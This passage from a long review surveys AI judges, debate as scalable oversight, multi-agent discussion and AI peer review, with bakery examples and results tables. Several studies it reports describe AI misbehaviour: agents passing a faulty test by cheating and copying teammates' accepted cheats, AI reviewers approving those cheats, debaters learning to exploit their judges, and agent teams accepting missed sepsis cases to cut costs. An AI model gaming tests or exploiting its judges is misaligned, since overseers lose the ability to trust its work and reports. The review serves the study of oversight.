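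### Position bias

Many judges favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose a judge scores the randomised bakery plan 7.0 and a plan that compares this December with last December 6.8, but adds 0.5 to whichever comes first. If the December comparison comes first, it wins by 7.3 to 7.0.

| Order | Randomised plan | Last-December plan | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised plan first | 7.5 | 6.8 | Randomised plan |
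| Last-December plan first | 7.0 | 7.3 | Last-December plan |

Swapping the order of the plans changes the winner. A plan worth 6.0 would lose to the randomised plan in either order, so the bias matters mainly when the answers are close in quality.

The usual correction for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and record a tie unless the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judge calls. Randomising the order takes only one call per comparison and evens out the bias over many comparisons, but each verdict remains as unreliable as before.

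In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time when the order of the two answers was swapped, compared with 46% for GPT-3.5 and 24% for Claude-v1. The test was hard because the same model had written both answers and they were very similar.

When a judge reverses its verdict because the two answers were shown in the opposite order, counting the pair as a tie often loses little information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared the verdicts of four judges with an answer key. The judges were right 60–69% of the time on pairs where the order made no difference, but on pairs where it did, their first verdict was right 47–51% of the time, which is about chance.

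Current judges vary widely in position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how far the share of wins for one position differed from 50% across 21 judges. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Showing a judge the same pair again in the same order doesn't expose this bias. Qwen was among the most consistent judges on that test because it made the same biased choice each time.

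A low average doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts on harder material either. On Ebadian and colleagues' main set, which excluded the easiest pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound design about 66% of the time but chose it in both orders for only 43% of pairs, which implies that the order changed its choice on about 46% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 chose the sound design in both orders for 77.9% of pairs.

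When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation identified the planted flaw in 92% of cases, so most of these successes weren't lucky guesses. Recording a tie discards that explanation. It may be better to treat the explanation as an objection and check it, at least when it is specific enough to check.

### Length bias and agreement with people

Judges can also prefer longer answers that add no information. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. In Norman and colleagues' newer tests, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's verdict was close to zero for all 21 judges. But those tests used one prompt and didn't compare padded answers with their originals, so judges may still prefer padded answers.

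The usual argument for trusting model judges is that they agree with people. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons in Zheng and colleagues' data, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, these figures fall to 66% and 63%.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

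If "A", "B" and "tie" are equally common, two judges guessing at random would agree a third of the time. GPT-4's 66% agreement with people then gives a chance-corrected agreement (κ) of about 0.49, and people's 63% agreement with each other gives about 0.45. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people only moderately, but at least as well as people agreed with each other.

Norman and colleagues also report κ values of about 0.5 for judges with roughly 85% agreement, and they attribute the gap to chance. Chance can't explain most of that gap, since 85% agreement among three equally common options gives a κ of 0.78. The gap more likely comes from pairs that people called ties, which the agreement percentages exclude but κ seems to include.

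A judge can be reliable enough to rank systems but not to settle a single dispute. In *ComplexIF* (2026), three judges ranked 14 models almost identically, although one judge placed itself two places higher than the others did. On individual items that needed a model's judgment, even the two judges that agreed most differed about one time in 18, and κ was between 0.53 and 0.64. Random disagreements cancel out over thousands of items, but that does not correct a judge's wrongful rejection of a single answer.

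Agreement with people is also a poor target when those people, like the raters described earlier, favour replies that match their own views.

### How good current judges are

Norman and colleagues used three benchmarks made up of pairs of answers. In MT-Bench, the label is the answer human experts preferred. Each JudgeBench pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, and each RewardBench pair has a better and a worse one. The table shows how often some of the judges matched the label, excluding pairs that humans rated as ties.

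| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.3% | 85.4% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 89.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 82.9% |

MT-Bench barely separates the judges, while JudgeBench separates them by more than 30 points. By κ, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so the ability to predict what people prefer is a poor guide to the ability to recognise a correct answer. The best scores have risen a long way since *JudgeBench* (2024) introduced the test, when a judge built on GPT-4o scored 56.6%. (GPT-4o's higher score in the table comes from a different prompt and scoring method.)

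The tests switched off built-in reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4, which may have lowered their scores. A newer model isn't always a better judge. In *RankJudge* (2026), which uses longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 judged substantially better than Opus 4.7, and none of the revised prompts closed the gap. High scores on standard benchmarks also don't carry over to every kind of work. Opus 4.6 scored 95.6% on JudgeBench but was right in both orders on fewer than half of the tampered experiments.

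### Why debate might help a weaker judge

In a debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They reasoned that a convincing lie should be harder to maintain than to refute.

Suppose one debater says that the discount caused a 20% rise in the bakeries' December sales. The other replies that sales rose by 20% last December without a discount. The first debater can deny the figure, which the judge can look up, or explain it away, which gives the opponent a new claim to attack. Each exchange narrows the dispute until the judge needs to check only one fact. If honest debaters usually win such exchanges, training models to win debates will also train them to be honest.

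The argument fails if the honest debater can't find the flaw. Suppose a dishonest case has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the opponent has time to check 20. The chance of finding the error is only 2%, even if the opponent is sure that the conclusion is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated-argument problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes prover-estimator debate, a protocol that makes progress on the problem, but its guarantees hold only on average and rest on a weaker definition of what it means for both debaters to play well.

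Debate also needs a judge that can check the decisive fact and doesn't just side with its initial view. If both debaters are copies of one model, they may share a false belief that neither challenges.

### What the tests of debate found

Early tests gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. Some of that gain probably came from debaters quoting the passage, because debate helps less when judges can read the passage themselves.

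*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, code, logic and images. It compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer unopposed. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than in the hidden-passage tests. When judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

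A consultant assigned an answer to defend will often have to argue for a wrong one, which makes consultancy look worse than it needs to. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoided this problem by having a proposer write and defend its own answer. A critic chose whether to agree, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The score is the average of the F1 scores for recognising right answers and for recognising wrong ones.

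| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the critic made the judges more accurate, not just stricter. Their false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while their false rejection rate stayed roughly the same.

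Pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. There were only five pairings, so other differences between the models could also explain the split.

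In the successful pairings, the judge's accuracy was within 3 points of the critic's. Debate therefore let a weak judge perform about as well as a stronger model, which is mainly useful if nobody can trust the stronger model's verdict by itself.

Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Judges reached the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. For a single decision of this kind, one independent critique works as well as a full debate and takes less work.

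In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human and AI judges on little-known technologies. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, accuracy was roughly unchanged by consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

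The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but the final accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 participants chose correctly after the debate. The debate group also started with a lower score than the consultancy group, and the gap between their final scores could be due to chance.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A skilled argument for the wrong side may make a weak judge less accurate than it would be alone.

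Debate may be more valuable in training than in single decisions, where rebuttals seem to add little. Kenton and colleagues (2026), cited by Carro and colleagues, found less reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) after training with debate than after ordinary training on AI feedback. But debaters in another 2026 study learned to exploit their judges, and *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that superficial features could sway older models' verdicts on code.

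### Discussion among several models

Papers also use "debate" for a different method, which Du, Li and colleagues introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and a majority vote usually settles any remaining disagreement. No model has to oppose the others and no judge decides. Nilayam and colleagues' study, in which most changed answers were wrong, used this kind of debate.

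Discussion has to beat a simple vote to be worth its cost. If each of three models is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If three independent answers are each correct with probability 0.8, a majority vote is correct 89.6% of the time, almost 10 points more than a single answer. Real models share mistakes, so they gain less from voting, but a fair test should still compare discussion with a vote over the same number of answers. Huang and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, using nine answers for each method. Discussion scored 83.0% and majority voting scored 88.2%.

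More recent experiments suggest that discussion among copies of one model does little to improve accuracy. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judge each debate, after giving some of them true background beliefs and others false ones. When the copies reached separate verdicts and then voted, their final accuracy was 53.8%. When they had to discuss the case and reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

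Conformity explains much of the loss. When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed their answer 53.8% of the time, while majority judges did so only 5.1% of the time. Even without that requirement, minority judges who were right changed their answer more often (25.8%) than those who were wrong (17.7%). Carro and colleagues point out that this could challenge the premise that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The experiment didn't test debate directly, though, because the false beliefs came from instructions and the other panellists were not trying to refute them.

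Panels of seven different judges improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, while panels of seven copies of one judge fell slightly. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) found that discussion also helped mixed groups of three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not groups of copies. When the mixed groups estimated the number of disks in a jar, their agreed answer had a squared error about 16% lower than the average of their first estimates. Their agreed ratings of research papers were also closer to a conference's decisions.

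These comparisons don't settle whether discussion is worth the extra computation. The models exchanged messages for up to ten rounds, which took more computation than averaging their first answers. Someone with several different models should probably start with a vote, then test whether discussion improves on it.

### Critique within agent teams

Agents on a team can review each other's work, but this doesn't make anyone responsible for the result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single Claude agents and teams of nine to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders.

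The task was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The safety score was the share of cases caught. Teams scored lower on safety than single agents by 59 points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but by 5 or fewer with two other models.

The experimenters tried three kinds of review, in which coders reviewed each other, separate reviewers checked each coder, or the manager checked everyone. They then repeated all three with reviewers instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap, and neither did a group chat.

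Appointing a safety lead worked better. The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished system and let that coder change any file, which raised the safety score by about 26 points on average across the five models. The effect was uneven on two of them. Combining the safety lead with a written safety specification was the most reliable arrangement and raised the score by about 32 points. The combination was also the most reliable on a second task, a news recommender, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

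The transcripts suggest why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the recommender task. A reviewer can raise a correct objection that nobody acts on, as in the systems with low critique uptake described earlier, whereas a safety lead has the duty and the permission to fix the fault.

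The safety score is a detection rate, so a program could get a perfect score by treating everyone. The experiment therefore shows that teams accepted more missed cases to lower costs. It doesn't show that they built less accurate programs. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the right one, which is reasonable when a missed case is fatal but is still a value judgment.

Criticism can also fail after the critic has caught the fault. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and told them not to write code just to pass it. Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna broke this rule in 7% of cases when they worked alone, but in 94% when the team's shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

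Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The record almost always labelled the cheat as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw it there went on to cheat. The rejected code still showed them how to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly.

In another experiment, rejection reduced copying. Agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, but 68% of the time after reading a note that an audit had reversed the decision to accept it. Explicit warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

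Every problem included a test that code could pass only by cheating, so these rates would probably be lower in ordinary work. Still, a team that catches cheating in a piece of code has good reason to keep that code out of the shared record and tell the other agents what was wrong with it.

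## Stress-testing designs, plans and research papers

System designs and business plans can't be checked against tests or a single correct answer, as programs and olympiad problems can. Several designs may be good enough, and a critic can object to a design's priorities, assumptions or omissions without pointing to a false sentence. Whether the objection is right may depend on how likely some future event is, and its importance depends on what the owner wants.

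People also disagree about how serious a fault is, even when they agree that it exists. For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on GPT-5 to find objective mistakes in published AI papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of the mistakes it reported. The checker rated 76 of these as substantive, meaning that they could change a result or mislead a reader, and the researchers rated 86 that way. Both rated only 62 of the same mistakes as substantive, so they disagreed about 38 of the 100 that at least one of them rated substantive.

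### What a useful objection contains

Suppose the bakery owner wants to sell birthday cakes online. In the proposed design, a website saves each order in a database, and at 2 a.m. a program emails each of the twenty shops a list of the cakes to bake that day. Shops without orders get no email. A useful objection to this design would have four parts:

- The assumption: every email arrives before the bakers start work at 4 a.m.
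- The failure scenario: one night the mail provider rejects the message to one shop. The bakers see no email, conclude that nobody has ordered a cake, and bake none. The customer finds out at the counter.
- The evidence that would settle it: the mail provider's logs for the past three months show how often messages to the shops failed or came late.
- The cheapest change: email every shop every night, even when the list is empty. A missing email then signals a fault, and the bakers can look up the orders on the website.

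A vaguer critic might write: "The design has a single point of failure and won't scale. Consider a more robust, event-driven architecture." This sounds expert, but it leaves out which part would fail and what would happen to a customer. It is too vague for any log or test to disprove, and following the advice would mean rebuilding the system. Twenty shops selling a few dozen cakes a day put almost no load on a database, so the complaint about scale is probably wrong. The critic could make that complaint testable by naming a busy week and the number of orders at which the website would slow down, which the owner could check with a load test.

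An objection with all four parts can still be wrong. A critic might warn that two customers could book the last delivery slot at the same moment, when the database already refuses the second booking. But the owner would discover this in minutes. Some important worries are harder to settle, such as whether customers want to order cakes online at all. For those, the critic can propose the smallest useful trial, perhaps one shop for a month.

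AI-written reviews of research papers have similar defects, which *TADDLE* (Duan and Li, 2026) sorts into six kinds: misreading the paper, overlooking evidence in it, making unsupported claims, giving no direction for revision, applying double standards, and hostility. The paper notes that a careless person tends to write a short, evasive review, whereas a model that has misread a paper writes a long, confident one. Length and polish are therefore poor signs of quality. On 90 reviews that annotators labelled twice, agreement was almost perfect on hostility (κ = 0.94) but lower on whether a review was deficient at all (κ = 0.64).

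### Asking human reviewers to be specific

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-controlled experiment on research papers, which used AI to criticise reviewers' comments instead of the papers. The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, to receive feedback from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system looked for comments that were vague, unprofessional or already answered in the paper. Two models drafted suggestions, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones, and a fifth formatted the result. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and the papers' authors never saw it.

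One reviewer objected that three theorems needed a strong assumption. The system asked when that assumption would fail, and the reviewer then cited earlier work that did not need it and asked what prevented extending the proof. Another reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead.

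Among reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Some reviews selected for feedback got none, mostly because they didn't need it. A strict randomised comparison must count all the selected reviews, and the revision rate is then at least 22.4%, still more than double the control rate.

Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But the sample came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions they received, so the result overstates the effect on a typical review. Papers with at least one selected review had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for the others, and the difference wasn't significant. The trial shows that feedback made some objections more specific, but it didn't measure whether the revised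 objections were more often true.

### TriAdReview

*TriAdReview* (Zhou, Dai and Ling, 2026) tested how hostile reviewers affect whole technical documents. DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote each document, and two other models reviewed it. One, agnes-2.0-flash, played devil's advocate and looked for over-engineering. The other, mimo-v2.5-pro, played "proposal destroyer" and looked for crashes, data loss and security gaps. They had to explain, for every suggestion, why the current design would fail. If DeepSeek rejected a suggestion, a judge ruled for one side or imposed a compromise.

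The experiment used five tasks: architecture design, code generation, proposal review, security audit and requirements analysis. It ran each task five times in each of three configurations, for a total of 75 runs. Two models scored every document from 1 to 10 on completeness, technical depth, feasibility, novelty and clarity, for a maximum of 50.

| Configuration | Handling of suggestions | Rounds | Main score |
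|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | none | 0 | 23.8 |
| One reviewer | generator adopts them all | 1 | 24.7 |
| Two reviewers | judge settles disputes | 2 | 26.2 |

The full system scored 10.1% higher than the generator alone. The gains were 27.6% on the security audit, 20.8% on code and 15.6% on architecture. Scores barely changed on proposal review (−0.8%) and fell 7.5% on requirements analysis. In requirements analysis, the reviewers cut parts the document needed, such as a module for real-time sentiment analysis, and the average completeness score fell from 4.4 to 2.8. Telling the first reviewer to look instead for missing requirements narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

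Zhou and colleagues conclude that adversarial review improves a first draft that contains too much and harms one that contains too little. This is plausible, but only one of the five tasks is an example of the second case. In the security audit, the same two reviewers *raised* completeness by 1.6 points.

The overall gain is also less certain than its statistical significance suggests, because significance was calculated across individual runs, and repeated runs of the same task are not separate tests of whether the method works on new tasks. Treating the five tasks as five observations gives an average gain of about 11% with a standard error of nearly 7 points, which is compatible with no gain. Nearly half of the 2.4-point improvement came from novelty, and only 0.3 points came from completeness and feasibility combined.

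The main scorer was DeepSeek, which also generated the documents in all three configurations. A preference for its own style therefore wouldn't obviously favour the full system, but it may have missed the same faults when scoring as when writing. The second scorer was mimo, one of the reviewers, which might be expected to favour documents that followed its own suggestions. But it found a gain of only 2.7% (from 29.4 to 30.2), which was not significant.

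The judging had a similar weakness. No model was supposed to rule on its own dispute, but DeepSeek was the judge when it rejected one of mimo's suggestions. Rulings favoured the generator in 58.0% of the 212 disputes, the reviewer in 15.1% and a compromise in 26.9%.

The reviewers also saw at most 3,000 characters of each document, which is about a page. A reviewer with one page of a long requirements document can't tell what the rest covers, or why a component that seems unnecessary is there. This limit, rather than a general bias towards simplification, could explain some of the harmful cuts.

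A run of the full system cost $0.117, seven times as much as the generator alone. For the same money, DeepSeek could have written seven drafts for a scorer to choose from, or revised its own draft several times, but the experiment included neither. The experiment also had no neutral reviewer, and the one-reviewer and two-reviewer systems also differ in the number of rounds and how they handle disputes. The results therefore can't show whether the hostile prompts, the second reviewer, the judge or the extra round produced the gain.

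### A critic for insurance decisions

Insurance underwriters decide whether to cover a business and on what terms. Their work calls for judgement, but it follows written guidelines, so it is easier to mark than a system design. In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, Roy and Singh (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 500 cases, using expert decisions as the reference. A second copy of the model acted as a "skeptical internal reviewer", checking each stated fact against the application and inventing at least one stress scenario. The first copy then revised its recommendation once, and a person would make the final decision.

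In one case, a restaurant stated in its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed cocktails. The first copy recommended standard cover. The critic flagged the contradiction, and the revised recommendation made cover conditional on the restaurant clarifying whether it sold alcohol.

Accuracy rose from 92% to 96%, and the share of outputs with invented details fell from 11.3% to 3.8%. The system would have wrongly accepted 5 risky policies, down from 18. The critic caught 87% of genuine issues, with 88% precision. Most of the benefit came from the 150 complex cases, where accuracy rose from 85% to 93%. On the 100 simple cases, it rose only from 98% to 99%.

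The comparison between the system with and without the critic is reasonably sound, since both versions handled the same cases. Roy and Singh don't report how many correct decisions the critic spoiled, but their significance test (p = 0.003) is consistent with roughly 30 decisions corrected and 10 spoiled. As in TriAdReview, the experiment had no neutral second reading and no control with the same amount of computation, so a polite request to check the facts might have worked as well. The comparison with human underwriters is less useful, because their accuracy is 100% by definition in the main results but 98% in the results for complex cases.

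### AI reviews at a live conference

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, on research papers submitted to the AAAI-26 conference. An AI system wrote one review, labelled as AI-generated, for each of 22,977 submissions in less than a day, at under $1 per paper. GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised its own draft before finishing the review. The reviews contained no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

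In a survey with 5,834 responses, 53.9% of those asked about the AI reviews called them useful and 20.2% disagreed. On a five-point scale, AI reviews scored 0.67 higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising new points. But they scored worse for dwelling on minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

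These differences call for caution because respondents chose to answer and knew which reviews came from AI. Authors also supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors judge reviews of their own work more harshly than committee members do, this imbalance makes human reviews look worse in the overall averages than they are. AI reviews had a smaller advantage among committee members than among authors.

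Among the committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the paper.

### Finding known errors in papers

Surveys can't measure what share of errors reviewers catch, so researchers also test reviewers on papers with known errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 91 real errors that authors had acknowledged in 83 papers. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, found 21.1% of them.

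A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reported a test on 29 of those errors, all in equations or proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them, and the full tool found 89.7%. The tool divides a paper into segments, spends more computation on the difficult ones, searches the web, and then merges the findings. In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim about a class of mathematical spaces, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

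Models have improved since o3, but by less than the jump from 21.1% suggests. SPOT also includes duplicated images, which o3 never detected, and o3 had already found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors when it had four attempts. The newer test also used a more lenient grader. Since the errors were already public, the model's training data or the tool's web search might have revealed some of them.

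Other tests use planted errors. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, used models to insert errors that undermine a paper's central claims, and let the reviewing model name up to ten suspect passages. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields. Their best system, OpenAIReview, reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting text. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in their own papers, and Biswas and colleagues planted 783 in papers from an earlier AAAI conference.

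| Test | Reviewer | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5, ten guesses | 39.1% |
| Biswas and colleagues | GPT-5, single prompt | 42.9% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-5, with a second pass to remove false alarms | 60.0% |
| Biswas and colleagues | GPT-5, full AAAI-26 system | 63.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5, single prompt | 59.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview | 71.6% |
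| Litvak | GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71% |

GPT-5's detection rate ranges from 39% to 64%, so a single figure for how well a model reviews papers means little without a description of the errors and the procedure. Breaking the review into steps helped in both direct comparisons, by 21 percentage points at AAAI and 12 for OpenAIReview. Combining different models also helped. Six models together found 83.3% of the errors in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, and the systems Litvak tried found 93 of 100 between them.

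### False alarms and petty objections

None of the planted-error tests in the table measured false alarms on its papers, because a comment about an unaltered passage might be right. The counts alone suggest a trade-off between catching more errors and making fewer comments. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning made about 70 comments per paper and caught 66 planted errors, while Claude Opus 4.8 made about 23 and caught 52.

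The best estimate of precision comes from a separate part of the study by Bianchi and colleagues, in which researchers checked 316 reported mistakes in 60 published papers and confirmed 83.2% of them. In SPOT, o3's precision was 6.1%, but any objection outside the test's list of acknowledged errors counted as false. The two figures therefore measure different things, and they come from different models.

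Precision of 83.2% is encouraging, but it applies only to objective mistakes, such as those in formulas, tables and references. The checker had instructions to ignore novelty and experimental design, which are closer to what a critic of a plan must judge. Its false alarms often came from unusual notation or errors in converting the PDF to text. In one case the conversion dropped a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as an error in the paper.

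Even an accurate list of small mistakes can be useless for judging whether a paper is good. The checker reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 published papers, so rejecting every paper with a reported mistake would mean rejecting almost all of them. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview made about 16 comments per paper on highly rated papers and 22 on poorly rated ones. The number of comments is some indication of quality, but a long list doesn't mean that a paper is bad.

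Users of a public version of OpenAIReview, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, cast 407 votes for its comments and 283 against. A model sorted the rejected comments by likely reason, classing 38.5% as false alarms, 22.3% as correct points that the author had dismissed, 17.3% as trivial and 15.2% as unreasonable demands for detail. Only 2.5% of comments received any vote, so these shares can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate. Among authors who tried Google's tool before submitting to the STOC and ICML conferences, more than 90% found it mostly or very helpful, but only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML described its feedback as mostly or entirely factual.

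### What the reviewers overlooked

AI reviewers seem weakest at judging whether a paper matters. The most frequent criticism in written comments on the AAAI pilot was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact. The full AAAI system found 76% of planted errors in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. Its significance stage had found 53% of the significance errors, so the final review left out some that the system had already found. When Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI comments on the same papers, people had written 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty and other concerns that applied to a whole paper.

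Omissions are also hard to catch. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were deletions. In one paper, no system flagged the missing details of preregistration (a public record of the plan made before the data came in) or the missing statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

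A critic that examines only what is written will have the same difficulty with the cake-ordering design, which doesn't mention cancellations. If a customer cancels at 3 a.m., the shop bakes the cake anyway, because the list went out an hour earlier. To find this problem, the critic has to list what a customer might do with an order, such as place, change, cancel or fail to collect it, and check whether the design covers each case.

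## What critics do for the people who read them

A person who reads a critique, like a model revising its draft, can act on the objection or keep the original. The bakery owner might fix a real flaw in her December plan, or drop a sound plan because a wrong objection was well written. Researchers studied this choice with human critics long before language models existed.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

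A devil's advocate is a group member assigned to argue against the position the group favours. The role is meant to prevent groupthink, in which members settle on an answer too quickly because they want to agree. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate's critique than with an expert's recommendation alone. This finding supports seeking criticism, but it doesn't show that assigning a devil's advocate is the best way to get it.

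In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people assigned to play devil's advocate with people who really disagreed with the group, and found that the sincere dissenters did more to stimulate the group's thinking. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives two likely reasons. People argue less convincingly for a position they don't hold, and playing the role can make them feel less accepted by the group.

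Listeners also have good reason to discount an assigned objection. Someone who objects unprompted has usually seen a problem and risks annoying colleagues by raising it, so the objection itself is evidence of a fault. An assigned advocate objects to every plan, good or bad. In the earlier notation, *d* and *f* are both 100%, so *d*/*f* is 1 and the fact that the advocate objected doesn't change the odds of a fault, though the content of the argument can.

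A model told to "attack this plan" will raise objections whatever the plan is like, as would a person assigned to argue against it, so the fact that it objects tells the plan's owner little. Allowing the model to report no faults restores some of the lost information. Unlike a human advocate, the model has no standing in the group to lose by objecting.

An advocate may not have to believe the argument. In one of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), human advisors argued for a randomly assigned answer to a science or logic question. The instructions to the people they advised did not mention the assignment. Advisors won people over 50% of the time when they had chosen the assigned answer themselves and 48% of the time when they had not. Belief seemed to matter more when the assigned answer was wrong.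 Advisors who had chosen that wrong answer themselves succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 26% for those who had chosen the right one. These groups were small, and winning someone over on a quiz question is different from making a group think harder. Still, assigned advocates may be weaker partly because everyone knows they were assigned.

### Models as devil's advocates

Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model would avoid the human advocate's problems. They put 350 people into 120 groups, initially of three, and asked each group to predict whether each of eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, the group saw a prediction from a separate AI system, discussed the case in a chat and decided by majority.

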